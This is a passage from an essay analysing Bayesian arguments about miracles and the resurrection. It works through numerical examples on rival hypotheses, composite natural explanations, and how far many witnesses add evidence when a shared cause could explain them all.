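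In *More Response Bayes, Skeptics, and the Resurrection*, Blais answers that only the posterior matters, because someone can always invent a just-so story that would make the evidence certain if it were true. His example is the hypothesis that gremlins run his car. He says the evidence for it is "high" because a running car is much more probable given gremlins than given "not gremlins", which includes alligators, planets and quarks.

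The example doesn't work as he describes it. If gremlins are not running the car, an engine almost certainly is, and a car with an engine usually runs. The probability that the car runs is therefore high under both the gremlin hypothesis and its negation, and the Bayes factor is close to 1. Alligators and quarks don't affect the average unless somebody thinks there is a serious chance they are running the car.

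His point is clearer with a coin. Suppose someone tosses it 20 times and writes down the sequence of heads and tails. The probability of getting exactly that sequence by chance is about one in a million. The hypothesis that a gremlin wanted that sequence and forced the coin to produce it makes the sequence certain, so its Bayes factor is about a million. But before the tosses, a gremlin was no more likely to want this sequence than any of the other million or so. If the probability that a gremlin was controlling the coin was one in a trillion before the tosses, it is still one in a trillion afterwards, because the one-in-a-million probability that a gremlin would want this sequence cancels the Bayes factor of a million.

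A large Bayes factor therefore cannot show by itself that a hypothesis is probable. McGrew does not claim otherwise, since she accepts that H remains improbable in Blais's own exercise. In *Response Bayes, Skeptics, and the Resurrection*, Blais objects to the emphasis in describing Bayesian reasoning as a comparison of P(E|H) with P(E|not-H), and says that reasoning is not Bayesian unless it also includes the prior. The objection is fair when someone presents a Bayes factor to an audience that will mistake it for a probability.

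### What a single rival leaves out

Blais's cancellation is exact only if every hypothesis he leaves out gives the evidence a probability of zero. Without that assumption, the posterior odds are

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(E|H) × P(H)] / [P(E|M) × P(M) + P(E|N) × P(N)]

Leaving out the last term makes the denominator too small, so H looks too probable. The next table keeps Blais's priors and his likelihoods for H and M but gives the evidence some chance of arising if N is true.

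| Probability of the evidence on N | Posterior of H |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 28.6% |
| 0.1% | 27.8% |
| 1% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 7.8% |

Here the error is small as long as the evidence is very improbable on N. With lower priors for H and M, even a one-in-a-million chance of the evidence on N is too large to ignore. Suppose H has a prior of one in a billion, M has five in a billion, and N has almost all the rest. The evidence is still certain on H and still has a probability of one half on M, so comparing these two alone again gives H a probability of 28.6%. But if the evidence has a one-in-a-million chance on N, then N contributes 400 times as much as M to the total probability of the evidence. The posterior of H is then about 0.1%, and that of N is more than 99%.

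In that example N is by far the most serious competitor to H, even though M fits the evidence 500,000 times better and a debater looking for the "best" explanation would probably choose M. The rival that most lowers the posterior of H is the one with the largest product of prior and likelihood, and tailoring a story to the evidence raises only the likelihood.

Comparing H even with that rival gives only an upper limit on the probability of H. If the posterior odds of H against M are 2 to 5, the probability of H is at most 2/7, because any further hypothesis can only take probability away from both. This helps a sceptic more than a believer. If a sceptic shows that a single natural explanation is at least as probable as the miracle, given all the evidence, the miracle is at most 50% probable, and the sceptic need not consider any other explanation. A believer who shows that the miracle is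 more probable than that explanation still has to deal with the others.

Richard Carrier, a historian and critic of Christianity, makes this objection to Than Christopoulos, who defends the resurrection and appeared with McGrew in the videos. Christopoulos had described the alternative in his calculation as "any competing hypothesis", such as hallucination, theft or legend. Carrier says the alternative has to include every competing hypothesis, and combinations of them, because together they can be more probable than the resurrection even if each is less probable. For example, if a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 30% and seven rivals have 10% each, it is three times as probable as any of them but still probably false.

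Carrier rejects almost everything McGrew believes about the resurrection, but both want H compared with the whole of not-H. Carrier allows that it is usually fine to consider only the next most likely explanation, but not when all the explanations are unlikely. Blais's procedure also avoids the mistake, provided the user lists every hypothesis that contributes appreciably to the total, so his claim that a partition is unnecessary is misleading. He could drop N only because he had first assumed that H, M and N cover every possibility and that the evidence has zero probability if N is true.

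### Specified rivals in the social sciences

Social scientists face a similar choice in process tracing, their term for explaining a single event, such as the passing of a law. Some of them do this with explicit probabilities. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise researchers to compare a hypothesis with "clearly delineated rivals" rather than its bare negation. They say a hypothesis can be false in endlessly many ways, so nobody can judge how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false without first considering what might be true instead.

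Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. If A is innocent, finding the glove there may still be quite probable when the only other plausible killer is A's bitter ex-spouse, who might have planted it to frame A, but it is improbable when the only other plausible killer is a total stranger. If both are plausible, Fairfield and Charman recommend estimating the likelihood for each suspect separately.

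To see how much the choice of rival matters, suppose the prior probability is 50% that A did it, 10% that the ex-spouse did and 40% that the stranger did. The chance of finding the glove is 20% if A did it, 50% if the ex-spouse did and 0.1% if the stranger did.

| A compared with | Bayes factor for A |
| --- | --- |
| The stranger | 200 |
| The ex-spouse | 0.4 |
| Not-A (either of them) | 1.98 |

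A prosecutor who mentions only the stranger can call the glove powerful evidence against A, while a defence lawyer who mentions only the ex-spouse can say that it points away from A. Both are right about the comparison they chose. Overall, the glove raises the probability that A did it from 50% to about 66%. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) make the general point in *Understanding Bayesianism* that evidence which supports a hypothesis over one rival can undermine it relative to another. They say that we can't ask whether evidence supports a hypothesis until we have identified a rival to compare it with.

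That last claim need not contradict McGrew, who measures support against the negation, because Fairfield and Charman still give the negation a probability. They subtract the posterior for A from 1 to get the probability that A is innocent, and they note that this assumes the ex-spouse and the stranger are the only other possible killers. Bennett and colleagues also show how to recover the posteriors from comparisons between pairs. They take one hypothesis as a reference and find the posterior odds of each of the others against it. The probability of the reference hypothesis is then 1/(1 + the sum of those odds). With A as the reference, the odds are 0.5 for the ex-spouse and 0.004 for the stranger, so A's probability is 1/1.504, or 66.5%. The formula works only if exactly one of the hypotheses is true, so the researcher still needs a partition.

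Fairfield and Charman think that the bare negation also leads people to choose careless priors. They criticise Andrew Bennett's earlier analysis of why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Bennett considered three explanations, namely deterrence, a lack of military usefulness and a moral taboo, and remarked that they seemed equally plausible at first glance. He then gave the taboo a prior of 40% and its negation 60%. If the three really were equally plausible, the taboo should have had a third and its negation two thirds. (Equal priors would be a poor rule for miracles, since most people have good reason to think that a mistake is more common than a resurrection. Fairfield and Charman also allow priors that reflect what the researcher already knows.)

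In an appendix, Fairfield and Charman apply their method to a 2005 tax reform in Chile, when the right-wing opposition voted to abolish a tax benefit that mainly helped the rich. Inequality had become a major issue in a close presidential race when President Ricardo Lagos publicly challenged the opposition to end the benefit for the sake of equality. Their hypothesis is that the opposition gave in because refusing might have cost it votes. The negation is that the opposition would have accepted the reform anyway. They replace this negation with three specific explanations: a tradition of cooperation between the parties, the pull of the average voter's interests, and a declining stake in the benefit among the opposition's wealthy supporters. They say they are assuming that these three cover the whole negation, and that several causes may have worked together.

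Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, considers completeness the harder of their requirements. Researchers can usually word their hypotheses so that no two are true together, but they can never be sure that they have listed every possibility. Fairfield and Charman accept that researchers can at best make an "inference to the best existing explanation" and must redo the analysis when a new explanation appears. A posterior for the resurrection calculated from a list of named alternatives has the same catch-all problem.

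The Chilean case differs from a miracle claim because everyone agrees that the reform passed, so "nothing happened" isn't among the rival explanations. In a dispute about the resurrection, the two sides agree that people reported the event but disagree about whether it took place. They can still follow the Chilean method by treating the existence of the reports as settled and asking what caused them. "Nothing special happened" is then largely ruled out at the start, as Blais wants, and only the details of the reports remain to be weighed. But the prior for the resurrection must then be its probability given that such reports exist, and the existence of the reports can't count as evidence a second time.

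## Does the probability of naturalism carry over to a particular natural explanation?

In the comments on her March 2025 post, McGrew describes a professional probability theorist who, while discussing miracles, kept switching between naturalism in general and a conjunction of several theories that someone had developed to account for the evidence for the resurrection. Because a miracle has a low prior, the theorist assumed that any naturalistic hypothesis, "however convoluted", must have a higher one. McGrew thinks this error is widespread. She does not name the theorist, so nobody can check the story, but the mistake is easy to make. A sceptic who is sure that nothing supernatural ever happens can come to feel equally sure of whichever natural explanation is under discussion.

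### Broad claims and narrow ones

General naturalism is the view that only natural causes operate. It entails not-H for every miracle claim H, but leaves open what did happen in each case. Not-H is broader than naturalism, because H can be false even if other miracles happen. For example, a Catholic who believes in miracles can still attribute a statue's wet face to condensation. A particular natural explanation, such as condensation, is much narrower than not-H.

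"A leaking roof wet the statue" cannot be more probable than "something natural wet the statue", and it may be far less probable, because it adds an assumption. A sceptic who is 99.9% sure that the cause was natural could give the leaking roof any probability from zero to 99.9%.

General naturalism can limit the prior of the miracle. Someone who gives naturalism a probability of 99.9% has at most 0.1% left for this miracle. Millican thinks sceptics should argue this way. In his view, the lack of good evidence for any supernatural intervention justifies rejecting a miracle report, and the evidence for the particular law that the miracle would break matters little, since believers accept that law too. If he is right, the poor record of miracle claims counts against a miraculous explanation of the weeping statue, but it gives no reason to prefer one natural explanation, such as a leaking roof,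 to another, such as a burst pipe.

The 0.1% limit applies only before we consider the evidence. McGrew (2010), in *Pure philosophy of religion*, accuses the philosopher Alvin Plantinga of missing the equivalent point about theism. Plantinga had argued that if an agnostic gives God's existence a probability of about 0.5, the probability that God raised Jesus must be lower than that. McGrew replies that evidence for the miracle would also raise the probability that God exists, so the miracle's probability could rise above 0.5. The same reasoning applies to naturalism. Suppose naturalism starts at 99.9% and a particular miracle at one in 10,000. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100,000 in favor of the miracle would raise its probability to about 91%. Naturalism is incompatible with the miracle, so its probability could then be no higher than about 9%.

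### What a conjunction costs

A composite natural explanation combines several natural events to account for one miracle report. Its probability follows from the chain rule, which extends the rule for adding one auxiliary to any number of them. For four parts A, B, C and D,

P(A and B and C and D|not-H) = P(A|not-H) × P(B|not-H and A) × P(C|not-H and A and B) × P(D|not-H and A and B and C)

Suppose the statue's face was wet on Good Friday, although the caretaker had signed a sheet that morning saying the church was dry. An inspector had passed the roof as sound a year earlier, and the repair log is missing. A sceptic proposes that rain came through the roof, that the caretaker signed the sheet without looking, that the inspector never went up, and that somebody lost the log. Suppose also that, if there was no miracle, each of these had a 10% chance before anyone heard about the statue. If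 they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001.

But a badly run church is prone to all four failings. Suppose one church in ten is badly run, and each failing has a 70% chance of occurring in a badly run church and a one-in-30 chance in any other. Each failing still has a 10% chance overall, since 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1/30 = 0.1, but the chance of all four together is much higher than if they were independent.

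| Part of the explanation | Chance by itself | Chance given the parts above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain came through the roof | 10% | 10% |
| The caretaker signed without looking | 10% | 50% |
| The inspector never went up to the roof | 10% | 69% |
| Somebody lost the log | 10% | 70% |

Multiplying the last column gives about 2.4%. A leak is some evidence that the church is badly run, and a careless caretaker is more evidence, so the fourth failing is hardly surprising given the first three. A critic who multiplied the four failings' separate probabilities would make the explanation look 240 times less probable than it is.

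However closely the parts are connected, the whole explanation cannot be more probable than its least probable part, which here has a chance of 10%. Some parts may also make others less likely. If the disciples stole Jesus's body, they are less likely to have sincerely believed that he had risen, so an explanation that includes both the theft and the thieves' sincerity is less probable than the product of their separate probabilities.

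The connection between the failings must also exist independently of the miracle report. The sceptic groups the four failings because all four are needed to explain the evidence, but this gives no reason to expect them to occur together. A shared cause such as bad management would give one, and a sceptic who wants the higher probability needs to find something like it.

### Two mismatched calculations

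The error McGrew describes is to skip this work and give the detailed story the prior of the bare negation. In Blais's moon landing example, the sceptic makes this mistake by combining prior odds of 1 to 99 with a Bayes factor of 2. The next table shows which hypothesis each number comes from in that calculation, in the believer's opposite mistake, and in the two correct methods. H is the landing, with a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood of 1, and M is the conspiracy.

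| Prior of the alternative | Likelihood on the alternative | Odds of H | Probability of H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not-H: 0.99 | Not-H: 0.02525 | 0.4 | 28.6% |
| M: 0.05 | M: 0.5 | 0.4 | 28.6% |
| Not-H: 0.99 | M: 0.5 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| M: 0.05 | Not-H: 0.02525 | 7.9 | 88.8% |

The first two rows are correct. The third is the sceptic's error, and its odds of 2 to 99 would be right only if the conspiracy itself had a prior of 99%. The fourth is the believer's error. It penalises the conspiracy twice for being rare, once through the low prior of 0.05 and again through the low likelihood of 0.02525.

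The third row gives odds 19.8 times too low, and the fourth gives odds 19.8 times too high. This factor is the prior of not-H divided by the prior of M, or 0.99/0.05. It grows as the story gets narrower, and would be about 42 for a story with a 2.4% chance given not-H and 10,000 for one with a 0.01% chance.

McGrew blames the error at least partly on not thinking in terms of partitions. A partition helps because it makes a person ask how much of not-H the story takes up. But every number in the third and fourth rows comes from a valid partition. A simpler check is to write out P(E|...) and P(...) for the alternative and make sure the same hypothesis fills both gaps.

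### Is any natural combination likelier than a miracle?

A sceptic could avoid the charge of switching by openly defending the assumption that even the most convoluted natural story has a higher prior than any miracle. Reppert (1998), in *Hume on Miracles, Frequencies, and Prior Probabilities*, attributes this view to Hume, and it has some basis in Hume's text. Hume imagines that all historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died on 1 January 1600, lay buried for a month, then returned and ruled for three more years. He would conclude that she had faked her death, even though deceiving the world would have been almost impossible and she had little to gain. Knavery and folly are so common, he says, that he would rather believe "the most extraordinary events to arise from their concurrence" than accept such a breach of the laws of nature.

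Taken literally, the claim is false unless the miracle's prior is zero. A story with ten independent parts, each with a 10% chance, has a prior of one in 10 billion. A miracle with a prior of one in a billion is ten times as probable. Adding enough such parts to a story will make its prior smaller than the miracle's, however small the miracle's is.

Hume did not apply the principle to every extraordinary report. Just before the passage about the queen, he supposes that authors in all languages describe eight days of darkness over the whole earth, and that travellers find the same tradition everywhere. He says that philosophers should then accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes. He could have put these reports down to knavery and folly too, but he thought so many analogies made some decay of nature probable. Millican imagines reports from every inhabited land, with no realistic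 chance of collusion, that the stars moved to spell out a verse of John's Gospel in Greek. He thinks this could be convincing proof of a miracle and suspects that Hume would have agreed. Keith Parsons, in *Hume on Miracles*, reads Hume as offering grounds for reasonable doubt. On such a reading, Hume needs only the weaker claim that the natural events required to explain the miracle reports we actually have are more probable than the miracles.

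Reppert tests the claim on the theory that the disciples stole Jesus's body. Critics of this theory say that many of the apostles, who would have been the thieves, died for proclaiming the resurrection, and that people do not usually die for something they know is untrue. The Humean answers that dying for a known falsehood is at most psychologically odd, while a resurrection breaks a law of nature, and that we have observed far more people staying dead than people being tempted to die for their own hoax.

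That answer compares a resurrection with one strange kind of behaviour, when the theft theory may require it of a dozen people. If each of twelve conspirators had a 10% chance of keeping up the lie to the death, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them would do so is one in a trillion. Members of a close group would influence one another, so the real figure could be much higher, but nobody can assume that it exceeds the prior of a resurrection just because every step is natural. (Reppert himself notes that theft and resurrection need not be the only choices.)

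Reppert mainly objects that Hume has no satisfactory way to set the priors. Hume appeals to how often things happen in experience, but frequencies depend on which cases one counts. In Reppert's example, a baseball manager is choosing between two batters. Wallace has the better average overall, .272 to .262, but Avery has the better average against left-handed pitchers, .302 to .242, and today's pitcher is left-handed. Against this particular pitcher, Wallace has 4 hits in 11 attempts and Avery has 2 in 10. The manager can't tell from the records alone whether ten or eleven attempts are enough to matter. Similarly, one can count the resurrection among miracles, among events reported in Scripture or among events reported by Peter. Christians and their critics also disagree about how many miracles in the life of Jesus were real.

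Reppert concludes that the sceptic needs a theory of priors on which the most probable miracle is less probable than the least probable natural scenario, and he calls this "a daunting task". He is right that this universal claim is hard to defend. But the difficulty of choosing a comparison group does not make a resurrection probable, and a sceptic can still judge that a particular natural story is more probable than a particular miracle. Reppert accepts that reasonable people can start from different priors, and says his argument gives apologists no way to show that everyone who denies the resurrection is irrational.

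### Some natural explanation, or this one

C. S. Lewis had raised a similar objection in *Miracles* (1947). He complains that historians will accept collective hallucination, the hypnotism of unwilling spectators or a sudden conspiracy among people with no record of lying before they will accept a miracle. He says nobody suggests such things except to exclude a miracle. He calls this procedure "sheer midsummer madness" unless we start by knowing that every miracle is less probable than the least probable natural event, and he questions whether we know this.

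Lewis has a strong case against a historian who believes in the mass hypnotism, but a much weaker one against a historian who thinks that some natural explanation is true but does not know which. Suppose a conjuror names a card that a spectator has only thought of. After the performance, the spectator considers 24 methods the conjuror may have used and gives each a probability of 4%. Methods the spectator has never heard of get 3.9% between them, and genuine mind reading gets 0.1%. The probability that the conjuror used a trick is then 99.9%, although no single method is more than 4% probable.

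The spectator is confident that the conjuror used some trick, but that confidence does not extend to every trick someone might describe. A friend may suggest that the conjuror bribed a waiter, hid a camera in the waiter's glasses and read the spectator's lips as they silently formed the card's name. If the spectator gives this explanation a probability of one in a million and mind reading one in a thousand, mind reading is a thousand times more probable than the friend's explanation but still unlikely.

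Hume makes the same distinction in a story about Cardinal de Retz, a seventeenth-century French politician. In the cathedral at Saragossa, people showed de Retz a doorkeeper who they said had lacked a leg for years and had regained it by rubbing holy oil on the stump. The canons vouched for the miracle and the whole town believed it, but de Retz did not. Hume approves of his view that one can reject such a report without tracing how the falsehood arose. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* likewise presents Hume as comparing a miracle with a "disjunctive rival explanation", namely that the witness is either lying or mistaken. This explanation includes no details of how the falsehood arose, so it avoids the loss of probability that added details would bring.

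The hypothesis of "some fraud or error" has a lower likelihood than a tailored story, because most lies and mistakes would not produce a town full of people who claimed to remember a doorkeeper with one leg. De Retz could use the high prior of "some fraud or error", but only with the average likelihood of the evidence over all frauds and errors. A sceptic who uses the likelihood of an elaborate plot among the canons must also use the lower prior of that plot.

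The atheist philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that for anyone who starts out agnostic, "one or other of the alternative explanations" will always be much more likely than a miracle. McGrew quotes this passage and answers that strong enough evidence can overcome any prior above zero. She is right that Mackie cannot say "always". But his claim is about natural explanations taken together, so it does not depend on any single one being probable, and it may be true of every actual miracle report. McGrew allows that someone could argue this about the evidence for the resurrection, though she thinks the conclusion is probably false.

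Believers can also confuse one natural explanation with all of them combined. An essay from Internet Infidels, a group that publishes criticism of religion, says that many apologists think testimony can establish a miracle even if the miracle is less likely than not given that testimony. One could reach this position by making the mistake Carrier criticised, which is to compare the miracle with each natural explanation separately without adding up their probabilities.

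### What the sceptic has to show

A sceptic can admit that a detailed story is improbable and reply that the miracle is worse. For the story S to be more probable than H after the evidence, all that matters is that

P(E|S) × P(S) > P(E|H) × P(H)

If S and H make the evidence equally probable, S is more probable than H given the evidence as long as its prior is higher. Suppose the miracle has a prior of one in a million. The next table compares that with the prior of a story as the number of parts in the story grows. Each part has a 10% chance by itself, and the connected parts follow the pattern of the badly run churches.

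| Number of parts | Independent parts: story against miracle | Connected parts: story against miracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100 to 1 | 24,000 to 1 |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 12,000 to 1 |
| 8 | 1 to 100 | 5,800 to 1 |

The reply succeeds when the natural explanation is short or its parts are well connected, but it can fail when the explanation is a long list of unrelated accidents. Whether it succeeds in a given case depends on evidence the sceptic has to supply. For the statue, the sceptic could survey other churches to see how often roofs leak, how often caretakers sign without looking, and whether the two tend to happen at the same churches. The sceptic could also check the roof above the statue for an old water stain, which would make the leak more probable.

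The sceptic also has to justify a prior probability for the miracle. If people had watched statues on a million separate days without seeing one weep miraculously, the chance of it on a given day would probably be below about three in a million, though a believer may object that this statue on Good Friday doesn't belong in the same group as the others. With a prior of three in a million, the four connected failings, at 2.4%, would be 8,000 times as probable as the miracle, and they would remain more probable even if the true prior were a thousand times higher. Eight unrelated accidents, at one in 100 million, would be 300 times less probable than the miracle. To defend them, the sceptic would need grounds for a much lower prior, such as Millican's general case against the supernatural. The believer disputes that case.

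The probability of losing the log has to be included under both hypotheses, as with the clinic's missing laboratory report. If churches lose their logs 10% of the time and the miracle gives no reason to expect the loss, the believer has to multiply by 0.1 as well. A critic who leaves this out makes the miracle look up to ten times better than it should.

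## How much can many witnesses add when one rival story could explain them all?

Only a parish newsletter reported the weeping statue, but defenders of the resurrection appeal to many witnesses. If those witnesses are independent, even fairly weak testimony from each can add up to very strong evidence. But if one cause other than a resurrection could have led them all to say the same thing, witnesses after the first few may add no further support.

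### When Bayes factors multiply

Two people who saw the same car crash will probably both report it, so anyone who hears one report should expect the other. The crash explains this connection. If nothing else connects the reports, they are conditionally independent, which means that once we suppose either that the crash happened or that it did not, learning of one report does not change the probability of the other.

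When reports T1 to Tn are independent both given M and given not-M, their Bayes factors multiply:

P(T1 and ... and Tn|M) / P(T1 and ... and Tn|not-M) = [P(T1|M) / P(T1|not-M)] × ... × [P(Tn|M) / P(Tn|not-M)]

If six independent witnesses each have a Bayes factor of 10, their combined Bayes factor is one million. Richard Price used this kind of reasoning against Hume to argue that agreement among independent witnesses can make a very improbable event credible. Timothy McGrew, quoted in Blais's *sometimes more testimony is worse*, says that enough independent testimonies "will overcome any finite presumption against a miracle", as long as each has some minimum force.

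Christopoulos offers a proof that requires only that each testimony have a Bayes factor above 1, which is not quite enough. If the first witness has a factor of 2, the second 1.25, the third 1.11, and the nth 1 + 1/n², the product never reaches 3.7. McGrew's minimum force rules out such cases. Blais first objected that the proof does not cover a finite number of witnesses, but later conceded that this was sloppy. His remaining objection is that someone has to show that the witnesses are independent, and that this gets harder as their number grows.

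### One witness to many events

More testimony can also make a story less credible. The philosopher Robert Fogelin, defending Hume, imagines a man called Henry telling his friends about chance meetings with celebrities. Henry says he bumped into Woody Allen in a bookshop, sat next to Desmond Tutu on a plane and met Osama bin Laden at a disco in Beirut. Each story is believable by itself, but as the list grows his friends stop believing any of them. Fogelin concludes that extreme improbability is enough to discredit testimony, whatever its source, and that this applies to miracle reports too.

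McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, replies that Henry loses credibility for a more specific reason. She gives a prior of 1% to each meeting and to the hypothesis that Henry is an extravagant liar. She assumes that he has an 80% chance of telling a given story if he is a liar or if the meeting took place, and no chance otherwise. His first story raises the probability of that meeting and the probability that he is a liar to just over 50% each. His second story is further evidence that he is a liar, but no evidence for the first meeting. After three stories he is almost certainly a liar, and the probability of each meeting is back to about 1%.

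The same numbers give the opposite result when different people report a single event. In the next table, the third column assumes the witnesses are independent. The last column keeps each witness's 1% chance of being a liar but includes a 0.1% chance that they all agreed to tell the same lie.

| Number of reports | Henry: probability of the first meeting | Independent witnesses to one event | Witnesses who may have colluded |
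| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 99.0% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 99.99% | 91.0% |

McGrew compares Henry to someone who wins three lotteries of 100 tickets each. If the draws are fair, three wins are as improbable as one win in a lottery of a million tickets, but they are much better evidence of cheating, because one cheat explains all three. Fogelin is therefore wrong to say that only the improbability matters.

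McGrew has accused Blais of confusing the two kinds of case in Blais's post about testimony making things worse. Blais answers that he was describing his own experience of investigating dozens of miracle claims, none of which held up, so the next one would not easily persuade him. That record is relevant to how often such reports are false, but it does not show that a second witness to the same event makes the event less probable.

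Henry's case is closer to that of an author who reports many miracles. Blais imagines meeting a man at a party who seems to be a competent astronomer until he earnestly describes a friend's abduction by aliens. Blais would then start to doubt the man's credentials, and he thinks the Gospel writers' miracle stories should count against their reliability in the same way. An important difference is that Henry's meetings are unrelated to each other, whereas if Jesus worked one miracle, it becomes more probable that he worked others. A believer therefore does not have to treat each miracle as a separate coincidence.

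### A cause that the witnesses share

In the last column of the table, the probability of the event would stay at about 91% even with a thousand witnesses. To see why, let C be a cause that would produce every report without the event, and let c be its probability given not-H. If C is absent, suppose each report still has an independent chance b of arising. Then

P(T1 and ... and Tn|not-H) = c + (1 − c) × bⁿ

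Adding witnesses shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The Bayes factor for all the testimony together therefore cannot exceed 1/c, the same limit that applies with any tailored alternative.

Suppose H would make every report certain, b is one in 1,000 and c is one in a billion.

| Witnesses | Total if independent | Total with the shared cause | Factor added by the last witness |
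| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 999,000 | 999 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 500 million | 500 |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 999 million | 2 |
| 5 | 1,000 trillion | 1 billion | 1.001 |

The first two witnesses add almost as much evidence as they would if they were independent, but the fifth adds almost nothing. If the first four reports were false, they would almost certainly be due to the shared cause, which would produce the fifth report too.

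Collusion is only one possible shared cause. Two newspapers may copy the same mistaken press release, or a crowd may see the same mirage. *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, a paper in *Mind*, argues that even witnesses who have not colluded lack the sort of independence that could challenge Hume's argument. Whether a particular group lacks it depends on how probable the shared causes are. For the witnesses in the table, a prior of one in a million would still rise to 99.9%.

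Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy student who makes videos about religion, raised two objections with McGrew about the very large Bayes factor that she and Timothy McGrew had calculated for the resurrection. According to McGrew (2024), *More on independence after a recent conversation*, he thought the number was too large for any empirical matter. He also thought that a rival explanation that accounted for some of the testimonies would probably account for more of them, so each additional testimony should count for less.

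McGrew is right to reject the first objection. As in the lottery, a report can be very strong evidence when an error would be unlikely to produce that particular report. If a newspaper is correct 99% of the time and its misprints are random, its report of 130 coin tosses has a Bayes factor of about 10⁴¹ in favor of the printed sequence. Adelstein's second objection is more serious, because people who wrongly believe in a resurrection all have a reason to report the same thing.

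### How the McGrews reach 10⁴⁴

The McGrews begin their calculation in *The Argument from Miracles* by assuming that we have substantially accurate copies of the four Gospels, the book of Acts and several of Paul's letters, and that disciples of Jesus, or people who knew them, wrote the Gospels. They trust what these books say about ordinary events as much as they would trust a similarly attested secular history. When the books describe a miracle, the McGrews assume only that somebody close to the events claimed it had happened. They also assume that Jesus died and was buried in a tomb.

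| Evidence | Bayes factor in favour of the resurrection |
| --- | --- |
| The women's reports of the empty tomb and the risen Jesus | 10² |
| The testimony of each of 13 men | 10³ |
| The testimony of all 13, if independent | 10³⁹ |
| The conversion of Paul | 10³ |
| Everything together | 10⁴⁴ |

The 13 men are the eleven disciples who remained after Judas's betrayal, his replacement Matthias, and Jesus's brother James. The McGrews count as evidence each man's claim to have met the risen Jesus and his willingness to die for that claim. They do not argue that all 13 were killed. They describe the deaths of Peter, James the son of Zebedee, and James the brother of Jesus as the best attested.

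To estimate the factor for one disciple, the McGrews consider what could have produced his testimony if there was no resurrection. A hallucination would have to be as detailed and persistent as those of severe mental illness, which is rare and has other symptoms that the disciples did not show. Some natural explanations have a higher prior, perhaps as high as 0.001, but the McGrews think these account for the testimony far less well. They conclude that the testimony is at least 1,000 times more probable with a resurrection than without one. For Paul, they estimate that a persecutor of Christians would have at most a one in 10,000 chance of changing so suddenly without a resurrection, and they choose a conservative factor of 1,000.

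A Bayes factor of 10⁴⁴ would raise a prior probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ to more than 99.99%. The McGrews acknowledge that this factor "tells us little" about the evidence if their assumptions about the texts are false.

In September 2025 the McGrews added a note that makes their argument depend more heavily on those assumptions. The paper had cited Gary Habermas's survey of scholarly writing on the resurrection to show that even sceptical scholars accept some of the key facts. The McGrews say they can no longer endorse his research as a guide to scholarly consensus. They find it "highly doubtful" that most liberal and sceptical scholars would agree that the disciples testified as tradition says they did. They add that their argument never crucially depended on Habermas, because they are prepared to defend the Gospels directly. They also say that by "general reliability" they meant high reliability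 and not just accuracy about the gist. In December they added a second note, which refers readers to Lydia McGrew's longer discussion of whether the witnesses are independent.

### Applying the ceiling

If a shared cause that guarantees the testimony of all 13 men has a probability of 10⁻⁹ given no resurrection, the Bayes factor for that testimony cannot exceed 10⁹. The McGrews' figure is 10³⁹, which is 10³⁰ times larger. It can be right only if every such cause has a probability of 10⁻³⁹ or less, about the chance of correctly calling 130 coin tosses in a row.

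The McGrews discuss one shared cause, other than the resurrection, for the disciples' testimony. On this hypothesis, O*, Jesus's body stayed dead, but God gave the disciples experiences exactly like meeting him alive. The McGrews say O* makes a disciple's testimony as probable as the resurrection does, "more or less by definition". They put the probability of O* given no resurrection at less than 0.001, because a God who demands honesty and could have raised Jesus would have no reason to deceive his followers. That may be a good reason to think O* very improbable, but if this probability is 0.0005, the factor for all 13 testimonies cannot exceed 2,000.

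A sceptic will think O* much less likely than that, since it requires a God. But suppose the sceptic thinks that, if there was no resurrection, the probability of God is one in a million, and the chance that God would then send such visions is one in 1,000. These figures alone give O* a probability of 10⁻⁹, before the sceptic considers any natural explanation.

Much smaller Bayes factors could still make the resurrection probable. The next table uses the McGrews' original factors for the women and Paul, on the assumption that both are independent of whatever the 13 men have in common.

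| Probability of a shared cause | Factor for the 13 men | Total factor | Posterior from a prior of one in a billion | Posterior from a prior of one in a trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 99.999% | 99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ | 99% | 9% |
| 10⁻³ | 10³ | 10⁸ | 9% | 0.01% |

The McGrews argue that the three groups were independent because the women spoke first and the disciples did not believe them, while Paul was persecuting Christians until his own experience. These reasons are sensible, but they come from the same books as the testimony. Blais thinks the Gospel writers drew on stories that had circulated for decades, and that such stories could describe 13 or 500 witnesses to something that never happened. He remarks that the number of named people at the Quidditch matches in Harry Potter does not make Quidditch more likely to be real.

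The comparison with a novel identifies another shared cause, though it is unfair to books that at least appear to be about real people. Suppose that, without a resurrection, there was one chance in 10,000 that writers would produce accounts like these even though the 13 men had never made such claims. The Bayes factor for the accounts is then at most 10,000, however many witnesses they name. The McGrews' calculation avoids this limit because it assumes that the men made the claims. A reader who is 99.99% sure of this may think it reasonable to assume it too, but the remaining doubt of 0.01% is 10³⁵ times as large as 10⁻³⁹.

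### Would dependence strengthen the case?

The McGrews quote the statistician William Kruskal's advice, "Do not multiply lightly", and say that independence "almost certainly breaks down" among the 13 men. But they argue that correcting for the dependence would make the evidence for the resurrection stronger.

Their argument compares two ratios:

P(D1 and ... and D13|R) / [P(D1|R) × ... × P(D13|R)]

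P(D1 and ... and D13|not-R) / [P(D1|not-R) × ... × P(D13|not-R)]

D1 is the first man's testimony, D2 the second's, and so on. Each ratio is 1 if the testimonies are independent given that hypothesis. The correct Bayes factor is 10³⁹ (the product of the individual Bayes factors) times the first ratio, divided by the second. So dependence strengthens the case for the resurrection if the first ratio is larger than the second.

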